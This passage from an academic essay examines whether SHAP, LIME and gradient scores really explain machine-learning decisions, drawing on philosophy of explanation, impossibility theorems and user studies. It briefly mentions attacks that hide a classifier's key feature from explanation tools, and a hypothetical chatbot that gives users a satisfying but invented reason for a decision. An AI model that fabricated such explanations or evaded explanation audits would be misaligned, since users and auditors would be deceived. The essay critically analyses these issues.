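For the loan, the ideal text would contain the bank's rule, the applicant's three features and how the decision depends on them. SHAP scores convey some of this. Someone who has never seen the rule can tell from the scores +0.292, +0.292 and −0.208 that income and debt counted equally in the applicant's favour. But scores do not always reveal the rule itself, as we saw with the bank that had three checks. The scores are therefore explanatory to a degree, and on Railton's account it makes no difference whether Anna or Ben is reading. But his account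 assumes a reader who hasn't seen the text, and Anna and Ben have already seen most of it because they know the rule.

On the ontic view, a score is acceptable only if it reflects a dependence that exists. Interventional scores meet this condition, but conditional scores may not, since they can assign importance to a feature that the predictor never uses. Even the interventional score for the missing guarantor needs care, because it reflects how applicants fare on average rather than what decided this case. An explanation of this decision, rather than of the predictor in general, would have to leave the guarantor out.

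### Explanations as answers to questions

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and context helps determine which question someone is asking. Suppose an engineer asks why a conductor in a power station is warped. The topic is the fact the engineer takes for granted, that the conductor is warped. The engineer may want to know why this conductor warped and another did not, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. The alternatives being compared form the contrast class. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason the engineer wants: the events that led to the warping, the standing conditions that made it possible, or the function that the warped shape serves.

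The background knowledge of the questioner and the audience also matters. It determines whether the question arises, and people use part of it to judge an answer by how far it favours the topic over the alternatives. They have to leave out the part that already implies the topic, for the same reason that Gärdenfors needed a contracted knowledge state. Van Fraassen admitted that neither he nor the other writers he discussed could say much about how to select the right part. Woodward and Ross name Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) as the other classic statement of the pragmatic approach.

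A SHAP chart answers the question of why the predictor returned this output rather than its average output. Some readers will have that question, but a rejected applicant might instead want to know why a neighbour with a similar income got the loan. The scores would be just as correct for this applicant, but on van Fraassen's account they would not be an explanation.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, apply the pragmatic view to automated decisions. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that the algorithm returned a "no", it has given a reason but no insight into how the decision came about. Besold and Uckelman count a reason as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. The second condition seems too strict, since people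 sometimes ask about decisions they can no longer do anything about.

Van Fraassen goes further and suggests that context can reverse the direction of an explanation. In his story, a guest asks why a tower casts such a long shadow over a terrace. The owner cites the tower's height. A maid later says that the owner built it that high because he had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace every evening. The length of the shadow now seems to explain the height. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, several critics reply that the owner's desire for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. This seems right, because the maid's account explains a different event, the building of the tower, and both explanations go from cause to effect.

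### The charge that anything can explain anything

If context decides what is relevant, a questioner could apparently choose any relevance relation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). In their example, as Lloyd and Anderson retell it, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. If the relevance relation is astral influence, a true description of the positions of the stars and planets counts as a relevant answer, and astrological theory may even predict the date from it. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that, on van Fraassen's theory, almost anything can explain almost anything.

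Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that Kitcher and Salmon missed a restriction in van Fraassen's book. Context determines which factors count, but only among those already relevant according to accepted science. Astral influence is not one of them, so van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy without grading the answers.

Woodward and Ross point out that, on this reply, any answer counts as a scientific explanation if it uses current science and a relevance relation accepted in current science. This gives no guidance when scientists agree that a model is true but dispute whether it explains anything. Lloyd and Anderson do not see this as a problem, because they think there is no other way to find out which relations are objective. Salmon, too, has to consult accepted theories before dismissing astrology.

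Research on predictors is a hard case for this reply because experts still disagree about what is relevant. They agree on how to compute conditional and interventional scores, but not on which of them explain an output. But predictors are far easier to test than most things scientists study, since anyone with access to one can change an input and observe the output. Explainers can therefore set an objective limit on relevance without waiting for a consensus, by counting a feature as relevant to an output only if changing it, perhaps together with others, could change that output.

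### Less surprise, but no explanation

Salmon's best-known example shows why relevance needs a limit of this kind. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not get pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but most people would not accept the pills as the explanation. Salmon was arguing against Carl Hempel's theory that explaining an event means deriving it from a law.

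Harding and colleagues note that the example also counts against theories based on surprise. Suppose a listener knows that the pills prevent pregnancy but isn't sure whether men can get pregnant, and so gives Jones a 60 per cent chance of avoiding it. On learning that Jones took the pills, the listener raises this to almost 100 per cent. The pills explain the outcome by Gärdenfors's test, even though they had no effect on it.

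Salmon first tried to solve the problem with statistics. Taking the pills does not change a man's probability of pregnancy, which is zero either way, so his account leaves the pills out of the explanation. But statistics alone cannot identify causes, because three events in a causal chain can show the same statistical pattern as one event that causes the other two.

A better repair is to keep the pragmatic account and add a causal requirement. Harding and colleagues treat explanations as acts of communication, but they also hold that a "because" statement is true only if it cites an actual cause. "Jones isn't pregnant because he takes the pills" is therefore false, even if it reduces someone's surprise. Halpern's definition also includes a causal condition.

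The requirement has to apply to the world, not only to the listener's beliefs about it. Someone might firmly believe that men who skip the pills always get pregnant. In every situation this person considers possible, taking the pills prevents pregnancy, so the pills meet all of Halpern's conditions relative to that K. Only a check against the real causal facts rules them out.

### Stories that fit the user but not the predictor

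For predictors, this is a check of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the predictor produced its output. Suppose the successful loan applicant believes that banks reward loyal customers. A chatbot that models this belief well could write that the bank approved the loan because the applicant had been a loyal customer for ten years. The applicant would find this clear, plausible and satisfying. But the predictor has no input for how long someone has been a customer, so the story does not explain the approval.

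Once the pragmatic view includes a limit on relevance, it no longer counts such a story as an explanation. The story also fails Besold and Uckelman's condition of approximate truth, which is weaker than the strict truth Salmon would demand.

Miller recognises that an explainer and a recipient may have different goals. If the aim is to gain someone's trust, Miller writes, persuading them could in some cases matter more than conveying the true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it leads them to act in some positive way. This might be defensible as persuasion, but it is hard to defend as explanation, and a user model would make it easier to do. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses the related danger of "explanation hacking", in which methods are so flexible that someone can show users only the explanations they find agreeable.

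User satisfaction alone is a poor test of an explanation, because people may be equally satisfied with a faithful account and an invented one. A model of the user can help in choosing which true statements about the predictor to include, but it has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

### Attributing causes and explaining them

Miller brings in the recipient for a different reason, the distinction between finding causes and explaining them. Causal attribution, Miller's term for finding causes, includes extracting a chain of causes and displaying it. Viewers may use the chain to construct their own explanation, but Miller argues that displaying it does not amount to giving them one. Miller adds that for most AI models, it is unreasonable to expect lay users to interpret such a chain, however it is presented.

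By this standard, even a perfectly accurate chart of SHAP scores is only an attribution. A data scientist may understand the decision from the chart, but only by working out the rest of the explanation themselves.

Miller also thinks that attribution is often the easiest part of the problem, because the causes are well understood and accessible from the underlying models. This may be true of a planning program with explicit goals and rules, but it is much less true of neural networks. The dispute over conditional and interventional scores suggests that attribution is still a substantial problem.

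Part of the disagreement between Miller and Strevens is about what "explanation" means. Hochstein cites Carl Craver's distinction between four things the word can refer to: an act of communication, a text, a mental act and an objective structure. Strevens is interested in the objective structure and Miller largely in the act of communication, so they can both be right.

A deeper disagreement would remain if the facts that explain an event still varied with the audience after someone had stated exactly what needs explaining. Woodward and Ross (2021), in the *Notes* to *Scientific Explanation*, suggest that in a thoroughgoing pragmatic theory, explanations depend on context in a way that making the context explicit cannot remove. Halpern's definition does not have this feature. Once Anna's K is specified, it is a fact about the predictor that high income guarantees approval in all four contexts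 in K, whether or not Anna is interested.

A follower of Salmon could even take Anna out of the definition by putting her knowledge into the question, which becomes "Why did the bank approve this applicant, when it refuses some others whose debt is just as low?" "Because the income is high" is then a correct answer no matter who asks. Woodward and Ross agree that traditional theories can easily accept this kind of dependence on the audience, because it only affects what needs explaining.

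The choice between these formulations makes little practical difference. Someone who wants to help Anna has to find out what she knows, either to write down K or to work out her question, and the scores do not contain that information.

### Scores as deliberate simplifications

The argument so far has mostly assumed that the scores are correct. Some critics deny this because methods such as LIME describe a simpler stand-in for the predictor. LIME fits a linear model even when the predictor is far from linear. Sullivan cites Cynthia Rudin, who concludes that explanations of this kind "must be wrong" and that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions.

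The philosopher Will Fleisher defends importance methods by comparing them to idealisations, the deliberate distortions in scientific models. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and ignoring them makes the relationship easier to see. As Sullivan summarises the argument, importance methods simplify in a similar way, draw attention to the features that make a difference, and focus on one causal pattern in the predictor. A linear model that misdescribes how the predictor works might still correctly show that high debt was the main reason for a refusal.

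Sullivan agrees that a falsehood is not always a flaw, but points out that some simplifications fail. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM had a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, counted deposits from roads only within 5 kilometres but counted those from farms much further away. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the simplification.

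To tell good simplifications from bad ones, Sullivan uses Strevens's theory of idealisation, which allows a model to distort only what makes no difference to the result. Let $b$ be the predictor and $e$ the simpler model that explains it. Sullivan considers three possible tests:

- **Mapping.** The two models give the same output for every input: $b(x)=e(x)$ for all $x$.
- **Elimination.** Removing any of the features that $e$ treats as irrelevant leaves the predictor's decision unchanged.
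- **Probability.** One of the other tests succeeds with a probability above some threshold $t$.

LIME and SHAP fail the mapping test. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method reached nearly 85 per cent agreement with the predictor, and LIME often scored lower. The test is harsh for methods designed to explain one case at a time. SHAP's base value and scores always add up to the output for the case being explained, but this guarantees nothing about other cases.

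The evidence on elimination is less direct, since Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests it. Sullivan relies partly on work by Slack and colleagues, who hid a classifier's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. Deliberate attacks show that failure is possible, but not how common it is. The German-Credit results of Mothilal and colleagues are more worrying, because the lower-ranked features of an ordinary predictor could change almost every prediction. But ranking a feature low is not the same as calling it irrelevant, so these results don't quite test elimination either.

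The outcome also depends on what "removing" a feature means. In the toy predictor of Mothilal and colleagues, SHAP gave the second feature a score of 0. That score passes if removing the feature means resetting it to its median, which leaves the output unchanged, but fails if it means lowering the feature slightly further, to 0.49, which changes the output.

In the loan example, SHAP passes the elimination test by default, because it gives every feature a nonzero score and so treats none as irrelevant. But it fails to separate the high income and low debt, which secured the loan, from the missing guarantor, which did not contribute. Isolating what made the difference is the main purpose of this kind of idealisation. Sullivan's analysis shows that Fleisher's comparison with the gas law needs testing case by case, though it is qualitative and doesn't show that every score misleads.

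As one remedy, Sullivan suggests combining several imperfect methods, much as chemists use two models of chemical bonds whose assumptions conflict. Attacks designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, so a combination might be harder to fool. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting results, and several explanations at once may confuse users.

People who use the ideal gas law generally know enough physics to see where it simplifies. Many people who see a chart of importance scores lack comparable knowledge, and an applicant could easily take −0.208 to mean that they were nearly refused the loan because they had no guarantor. A user model could identify the readers who need a warning about this, even if Salmon is right that recipients don't belong in the definition of explanation.

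The table gives the verdict that each position implies.

| Position | A bare score | A score plus a user model |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon and Strevens: explanations are facts | Explanatory as far as it correctly reports dependence | No more explanatory, but easier to understand |
| Van Fraassen: explanations are answers | An explanation only for readers who want to know why the output differs from the average | An explanation if it answers the reader's own question with scientifically relevant facts |
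| Harding and colleagues: communication with a causal requirement | Possible material for an explanation, if it reports real causes | An explanation if it tells this reader about real causes |
| Miller: attribution is not yet explanation | Causal attribution | Part of an explanation, once someone conveys the causes that matter to this person |
| Fleisher: scores are idealisations | Can give understanding despite its distortions | May help the reader to grasp the simplification |
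| Sullivan: idealisations must pass tests | Possibly misleading until it passes | Cannot rescue a failed simplification, but can help to convey the limits of a good one |

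## What a score reveals depends on what is known about the type of model

Anna, Ben and Carla know the bank's rule, but the applicant usually does not. What the applicant can learn about the rule from importance scores depends on which kinds of predictor they already consider possible.

### Two predictors with the same scores

Suppose the applicant receives the output of 1 and the three scores: +0.292 for income, +0.292 for debt and −0.208 for the missing guarantor. Count high income, low debt and having a guarantor as 1, and their opposites as 0. The bank's rule produces these numbers, but so does a predictor that simply adds up points:

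$$g=-\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{7}{12}\,\text{income}+\tfrac{7}{12}\,\text{debt}+\tfrac{5}{12}\,\text{guarantor}$$

For this applicant, $g=-\tfrac16+\tfrac7{12}+\tfrac7{12}=1$. In an additive predictor, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value of 1/2. Income and debt therefore score 7/12 × 1/2 = 7/24 each, and the missing guarantor scores 5/12 × (−1/2) = −5/24. These scores are the same as under the bank's rule, but the two predictors give different outputs for every other type of applicant.

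| Income | Debt | Guarantor | Bank's rule | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | No | 1 | 1 |
| High | Low | Yes | 1 | 1.42 |
| High | High | Yes | 1 | 0.83 |
| Low | Low | Yes | 1 | 0.83 |
| Low | High | Yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| High | High | No | 0 | 0.42 |
| Low | Low | No | 0 | 0.42 |
| Low | High | No | 0 | −0.17 |

The gap is widest for someone whose only advantage is a guarantor. That person gets a loan under the bank's rule, but their additive score is only 0.25.

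An applicant who knows that the predictor is additive, and that half the population has each favourable value, can reconstruct the predictor completely. Doubling the scores for income and debt gives their weights. Doubling the guarantor's score and reversing its sign gives its weight. The constant must then be −1/6 for the total to equal 1.

Someone who knows instead that the predictor always returns 0 or 1 can reconstruct the bank's rule from the same numbers. Of the 128 such rules that approve this applicant, only the bank's gives these scores. This is partly luck, since in the earlier example of a bank with three checks, two different rules had identical scores.

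An applicant who knows neither fact cannot choose between the two predictors. Any predictor that uses three yes/no features has eight outputs. The applicant knows one of them, and the scores give three equations for the other seven, which leaves infinitely many solutions. An additive predictor has only four unknown numbers, so one output and three scores are enough to determine it.

### Trivial, non-trivial and informative explanations

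*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) develops a general theory of this dependence on prior knowledge. It represents the reader's knowledge of the predictor $f$ as a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that $f$ might be, such as all additive functions. The reader also knows the case $x_0$ and its output. The theory considers the functions in $\mathcal F$ that give that output at $x_0$, and the subset of these that would also receive the same explanation $\mathcal E$.

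$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation is non-trivial if $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ is smaller than $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, so that the reader can rule out at least one function. An explanation that merely repeats the output is perfectly faithful but trivial. A plausible story invented without looking at the predictor, such as the chatbot's story about the loyal customer, is also trivial, because it could accompany any function in the class.

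Ruling out one function may not help much. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the features, such as whether income exceeds a threshold. Each path of tests ends at a leaf, which gives a fixed output. The tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path. The output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient (the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes) is zero almost everywhere. A reader who learns that the gradient is zero can rule out trees with a threshold at exactly this applicant's income, but almost nothing else.

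Günther and colleagues therefore also ask whether the explanation makes the remaining class less flexible. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is a class's ability to fit random noise. To calculate it, draw $n$ cases at random and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Find the function in the class whose outputs match these labels best, and record the average product of label and output. The complexity is the expected result over all draws and coin tosses:

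$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{\sigma}\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the random label of case $x_i$, and "sup" stands for the best match that the class can reach or approach. A class with a single function has a complexity of 0, because its matches and mismatches with random labels cancel out on average. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the class can reproduce any labels at all, the complexity is 1. An explanation is informative if

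$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$$

The scores are informative for the applicant, who knows that the predictor is additive, because they reduce the class to one function and its complexity to 0. They are trivial for Carla because she already knows the rule, so the class contained only one function from the start. She lacks information about the applicant, which this framework takes as given.

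An explanation can be informative even if the reader cannot reconstruct the predictor from it. The applicant who knows nothing about the type of predictor can still subtract the sum of the scores from the output to find the average output, 5/8. Günther and colleagues use the same step to prove that SHAP is informative for any predictor that is constant on each cell of a known grid. With enough random cases to put one in every cell, some sets of labels would require a different average, so knowing the average rules them out.

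### Why a gradient can be useless

Gradients are the clearest example of a score that reveals more or less depending on the type of model. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so its output and gradient at one point determine the whole function.

The gradient at a single point is no longer informative if the predictor can have tiny, steep wiggles, meaning that it may be any smooth function that stays within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a straight line. This holds however small $\varepsilon$ is. To prove it, Günther and colleagues take any random sample with any labels, and the function in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ that fits those labels best. They then bend this function in a neighbourhood of $x_0$ so small that it contains none of the sampled cases, until the gradient at $x_0$ equals the one in the explanation. The altered function belongs to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$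 and fits the sample exactly as well as before. Since this works for every sample and every set of labels, the two classes have the same complexity. The reader cannot tell whether the gradient describes more than a wiggle.

The same construction shows that gradients are uninformative over all differentiable functions with bounded outputs. Limiting how steep the functions can be does not change this. The gradient becomes informative only if there is also a limit, $\beta$, on how quickly it can change. With $\beta=0$ the functions are linear, and as $\beta$ grows the class approaches that of all differentiable functions.

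Every finite $\beta$ passes the test, even one so large that the gradient is useless in practice. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition separates informative from uninformative explanations but does not measure how much information the reader gets.

### SHAP on shallow and deep trees

SHAP is also uninformative if the predictor could be a decision tree of any depth, even though it averages over a large part of the population and, unlike a gradient, cannot be set by a small bend near $x_0$. The SHAP scores for $x_0$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. When features such as income vary continuously, almost nobody shares the applicant's exact value. A deep enough tree can therefore give each sampled case its own tiny leaf, match any labels, and still produce the required average output and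 SHAP scores.

SHAP is informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth and $n$ is large enough. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. Some samples use all of them, leaving none to adjust the tree's average, so certain labels conflict with the average that the scores imply.

Additive predictors show the same split. SHAP suits them unusually well, because each score is exactly the feature's contribution minus its average contribution. But if each contribution can be a tree of any depth, the scores are again uninformative. A user who sees the score for an income of €40,000 still cannot work out what the predictor would do at €41,000. Reconstruction worked in the loan example because each feature had only two values, so the score for one value, together with the average, determined the score for the other.

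Correlated features cause a further problem. Günther and colleagues consider two features that always have the same value, as in the example by Janzing and colleagues. Someone can change the interventional scores without changing any real prediction, by altering the predictor's outputs only for combinations of values that never occur. In this example, the scores are uninformative if the average output is already known.

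From results like these, Günther and colleagues conclude that a reader can deduce nothing tangible from current local explanations unless the developer vouches for the predictor's simplicity or the explanation's stability. That goes too far for SHAP. Even with a tree of unlimited depth, the scores reveal the average output, which many applicants would not have known. The framework counts the scores as uninformative because very deep trees can fit any sample and still have that average.

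### Predicting how the output would change

Many readers have a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP may answer it no better than a guess. The theorems cover every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its average. It is linear if, for an additive predictor, it gives each feature the score it would get on its own. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the case being explained.

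Bilodeau and colleagues show that a predictor can combine any score for a feature with any behaviour in a small interval around the feature's current value, whether rising, falling or flat. The score also depends on how the predictor treats the reference population, so changing the function outside the interval can produce the chosen score. The proof requires a continuous feature, a reference population with some members outside the interval, and a class of models that includes functions made of straight pieces, such as some neural networks.

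Suppose, then, that a user looks at the score and decides whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Call the probability of recognising a falling predictor the sensitivity, and that of recognising a rising one the specificity, each in the worst case. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A user can reach this limit by ignoring the score and tossing a coin. The theorem does not cover yes/no features like those in the loan example, but the two loan predictors show the same effect. The missing guarantor has a score of −0.208 under both, but adding a guarantor would raise the additive score from 1 to 1.42 and change nothing under the bank's rule.

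The worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took single-feature predictors of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the reference population, the sign of the SHAP score at $x=1$ disagrees with the direction of the slope in between a quarter and half of cases.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 cases from each dataset, they moved a feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting which direction would raise the output and at detecting whether the feature had much effect. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, where the networks had probably learned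 fairly simple functions, but no method did well on the images.

SHAP's formula compares a case with the average and was never meant to show which way the output would move, but people do use the scores for that. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

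Feature scores can also fail when the predictor is simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that SHAP and LIME can fail to identify the features that matter locally even when the features are independent and the computation is exact.

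*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends the problem to rankings. Its computer-checked proof shows that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking can at once be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. If income and savings rise and fall together, for example, one model may rely mostly on income, and an equally accurate one mostly on savings. A faithful ranking has to change when the bank replaces one model with the other, so it is not stable.

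### What a developer could add

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers supply the missing background along with the explanation. A bank could disclose that its predictor is a tree of depth three, or that its output changes only slowly as the inputs change. It could also guarantee that an explanation is locally stable by stating the most it can vary within a given radius of the case. A gradient with this guarantee is informative over all differentiable functions of limited steepness, while a gradient alone is not, because the guarantee rules out the sudden wiggles that the proof relied on. The applicant still has to trust the bank or an auditor that the guarantee is true.

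Some explanations already describe a whole region. An anchor, introduced by the designers of LIME, is a simple rule about the features with a stated precision, the share of matching cases that receive the same decision. An anchor with a precision of 100 per cent is informative even if the predictor could be a tree of any depth. Carla's full explanation of the loan, "Income high and debt low", is such an anchor and covers a quarter of the population.

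An anchor over the same trees becomes uninformative when its precision is 99 per cent. This seems too strict, because an applicant who hears that 99 per cent of similar people get a loan has surely learned something. The anchor counts as uninformative because a deep tree could place its rare exceptions where the sampled cases lie. The definition assigns no probabilities to the functions in the class, so it doesn't take into account that a reader may think such trees unlikely.

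A similar distinction applies to counterfactual explanations. An explanation that gives the nearest input with a different decision is informative even over very large classes of models, because it guarantees that no closer input changes the decision. The programs people use in practice return a nearby input without that guarantee, and their explanations are informative only over small classes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then querying the predictor many times. Their example, with ten features, tests whether a 5 per cent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect this sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. A bank can easily run that many queries, but an applicant usually can't. The method also requires knowing something about the type of predictor, because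 it needs a limit on how fast the output can change.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each explanation come with a card stating its limits, partly to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanation methods are suitable for high-risk uses of AI under the Act. Article 86 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*) gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and applies from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex did not postpone Article 86, but the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), so it is unclear how much use the right will be before then.

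### An ideal reasoner

Günther and colleagues leave the human recipient out of their framework. They assume a reader who can keep an entire class of functions in mind and work out everything that follows from an explanation. Few applicants would think of doubling their scores to recover the weights of an additive predictor, even if they knew it was additive. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness "necessary, but not sufficient" for a useful explanation.

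They also argue that no way of presenting an explanation can restore information it does not contain, which limits what a user model can do by rewording or rearranging scores. But a user model that represented the applicant's beliefs about the type of predictor could identify a missing fact worth adding. If the bank adds up points, saying so would help an applicant who already has the three scores more than any redesign of the chart.

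The framework also assumes that the reader's class contains the actual predictor. An applicant who wrongly believed that the bank added up points would reconstruct the additive score and find that it matched every number they had received. They might then advise a friend with a low income, high debt and a guarantor not to apply, even though the bank would have approved the loan.

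## How a reader's own beliefs shape what a score conveys

Günther and colleagues assume an ideal reader who draws every valid conclusion from an explanation and no invalid ones. Real readers start with expectations about how the predictor works, and these expectations affect what they conclude. Many of the experiments on this effect use saliency maps, which show importance scores as highlighting on an image or text. Others use tables and charts of scores for cases such as loan applications.

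### Expecting the AI to reason as we would

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a mathematical model of how people interpret a saliency map. In the model, people expect an AI system to reach the conclusion they would reach themselves. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible conclusion, and shift their belief towards the conclusion whose explanation matches most closely.

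Suppose an image classifier has labelled a picture $x$, and someone has to guess which label $c$ it chose after seeing the saliency map $e$. The model describes the guess with Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

The prior, $P(c\mid x)$, is the probability the person gives to the label before seeing the map. The likelihood, $p(e\mid c,x)$, represents how probable it is that the person would have given this map as their own explanation for the label. It depends on how similar the map is to $e^P_c$, the one they would have drawn:

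$$p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\exp\bigl[-\lambda\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{sim}(e,e^P_c)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The exponential comes from a law of generalisation that the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1987. According to this law, people's tendency to treat two things alike falls off roughly exponentially as the things become less similar. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how fast it falls. Yang and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine of the two maps, where $i$ runs over the pixels:

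$$\mathrm{sim}(e,e^P_c)=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

This equals 1 if both maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

One picture in their experiment had "toaster" and "quill" as its possible labels. Suppose that someone thinks the AI chose "toaster" with a probability of 70 per cent. The saliency map has a similarity of 0.8 to the map this person would draw for a quill and 0.3 to the one they would draw for a toaster, and $\lambda$ is 5. Under the model, seeing the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by $e^{5\times 0.5}$, or about 12, which raises its probability from 30 to 84 per cent. If a second person would draw the same maps but starts out 95 per cent sure of "toaster", the probability of "quill" rises only to 39 per cent, so this person still guesses "toaster" while the first guesses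 "quill".

The experiment used 89 images. A standard classifier had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants guessed whether the AI had chosen the true label or one particular alternative. A group of 41 people saw only the images, and their average answers served as the prior. Another 46 people also saw the saliency maps. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions that mattered for the true label or for the alternative, and their averaged drawings served as $e^P_c$.

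Without a map, people guessed 73 per cent of the time that the AI had chosen the true label, although it had done so for only a third of the images. With a map, they guessed correctly about 14 percentage points more often for images the AI had got wrong, and slightly less often for images it had got right. On 33 of the 89 images, people guessed less accurately with the map than without it.

The model reproduced this pattern without any information about whether the AI was right. Across the images, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's success at guessing. Yang and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the model at a time and tested each version on images they had left out when setting $\lambda$. All three changes made the predictions significantly worse.

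| Change to the model | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Ignore the map and use only the prior | 0.014 |
| Compare the maps by adding up pixel differences | 0.005 |
| Replace the exponential with a curve that does not fall steadily | 0.015 |

With the wrong curve, the model did no better than it would have without using the explanation, so how people generalise seems to matter a good deal.

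The correlation is high for a model with one adjustable parameter, but some of it must come from the prior, which the researchers measured on the same images. They also modelled an average reader. To remove careless participants, they excluded the people who differed most from the consensus before averaging the drawings, including 95 of the 160 who drew regions for the true label. This may also have removed some people who had a different idea of what matters. The experiment gives good evidence that expectations shape what people infer, but much less about how well one could predict what a particular person will infer. Yang and colleagues add that the theory still needs testing on text and tables, and that it depends on collecting drawings from people.

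### What a highlighted word leaves open

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) examines what readers have to add to an explanation themselves. It starts from psychological research on how people explain one another's behaviour. People refer both to things in the world that affected someone's view of a situation and to the view itself. They tend to understand AI systems the same way, whether or not the systems have anything like a view. Importance scores identify the parts of the input that affected the system, but not what the system took them to represent.

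Suppose a classifier labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader may assume that the classifier responded to a nationality, and compare the review with one that says "Indian" instead. Another may assume that it responded to a kind of food, and compare the review with one that praises the fish. The highlighting is consistent with both assumptions. Under Halpern's definition, each reader's K should contain both possibilities, but each reasons as if it contained only one.

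Someone with the wrong assumption will find out only when the classifier does something unexpected. Jacovi and colleagues therefore count an explanation as successful if it leaves the reader with a coherent picture of the system, meaning one that further observations do not contradict. In their view, faithfulness helps but is not strictly necessary. This is a weak standard for someone who sees few cases. The applicant who wrongly believed that the bank added up points had a coherent picture because they had seen only their own decision. Jacovi and colleagues partly address this by recommending that people be able to question the system and test their assumptions. They also call for research on the prior knowledge of different readers, since existing profiles often cover only expertise. Their argument is conceptual, so other studies have to show whether readers fill gaps in this way.

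### Answering questions that the scores leave open

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice when an explanation lacks the information they need. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79 per cent of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of predictors of disease risk:

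- a chart of how important each feature was to the predictor overall
- a plot of how one person's prediction changed with two of the features
- a counterfactual explanation
- the predictor itself, as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. With the importance chart, 68 per cent of participants judged that statement correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the plot, 53 per cent for the counterfactual and 50 per cent for the predictor itself.

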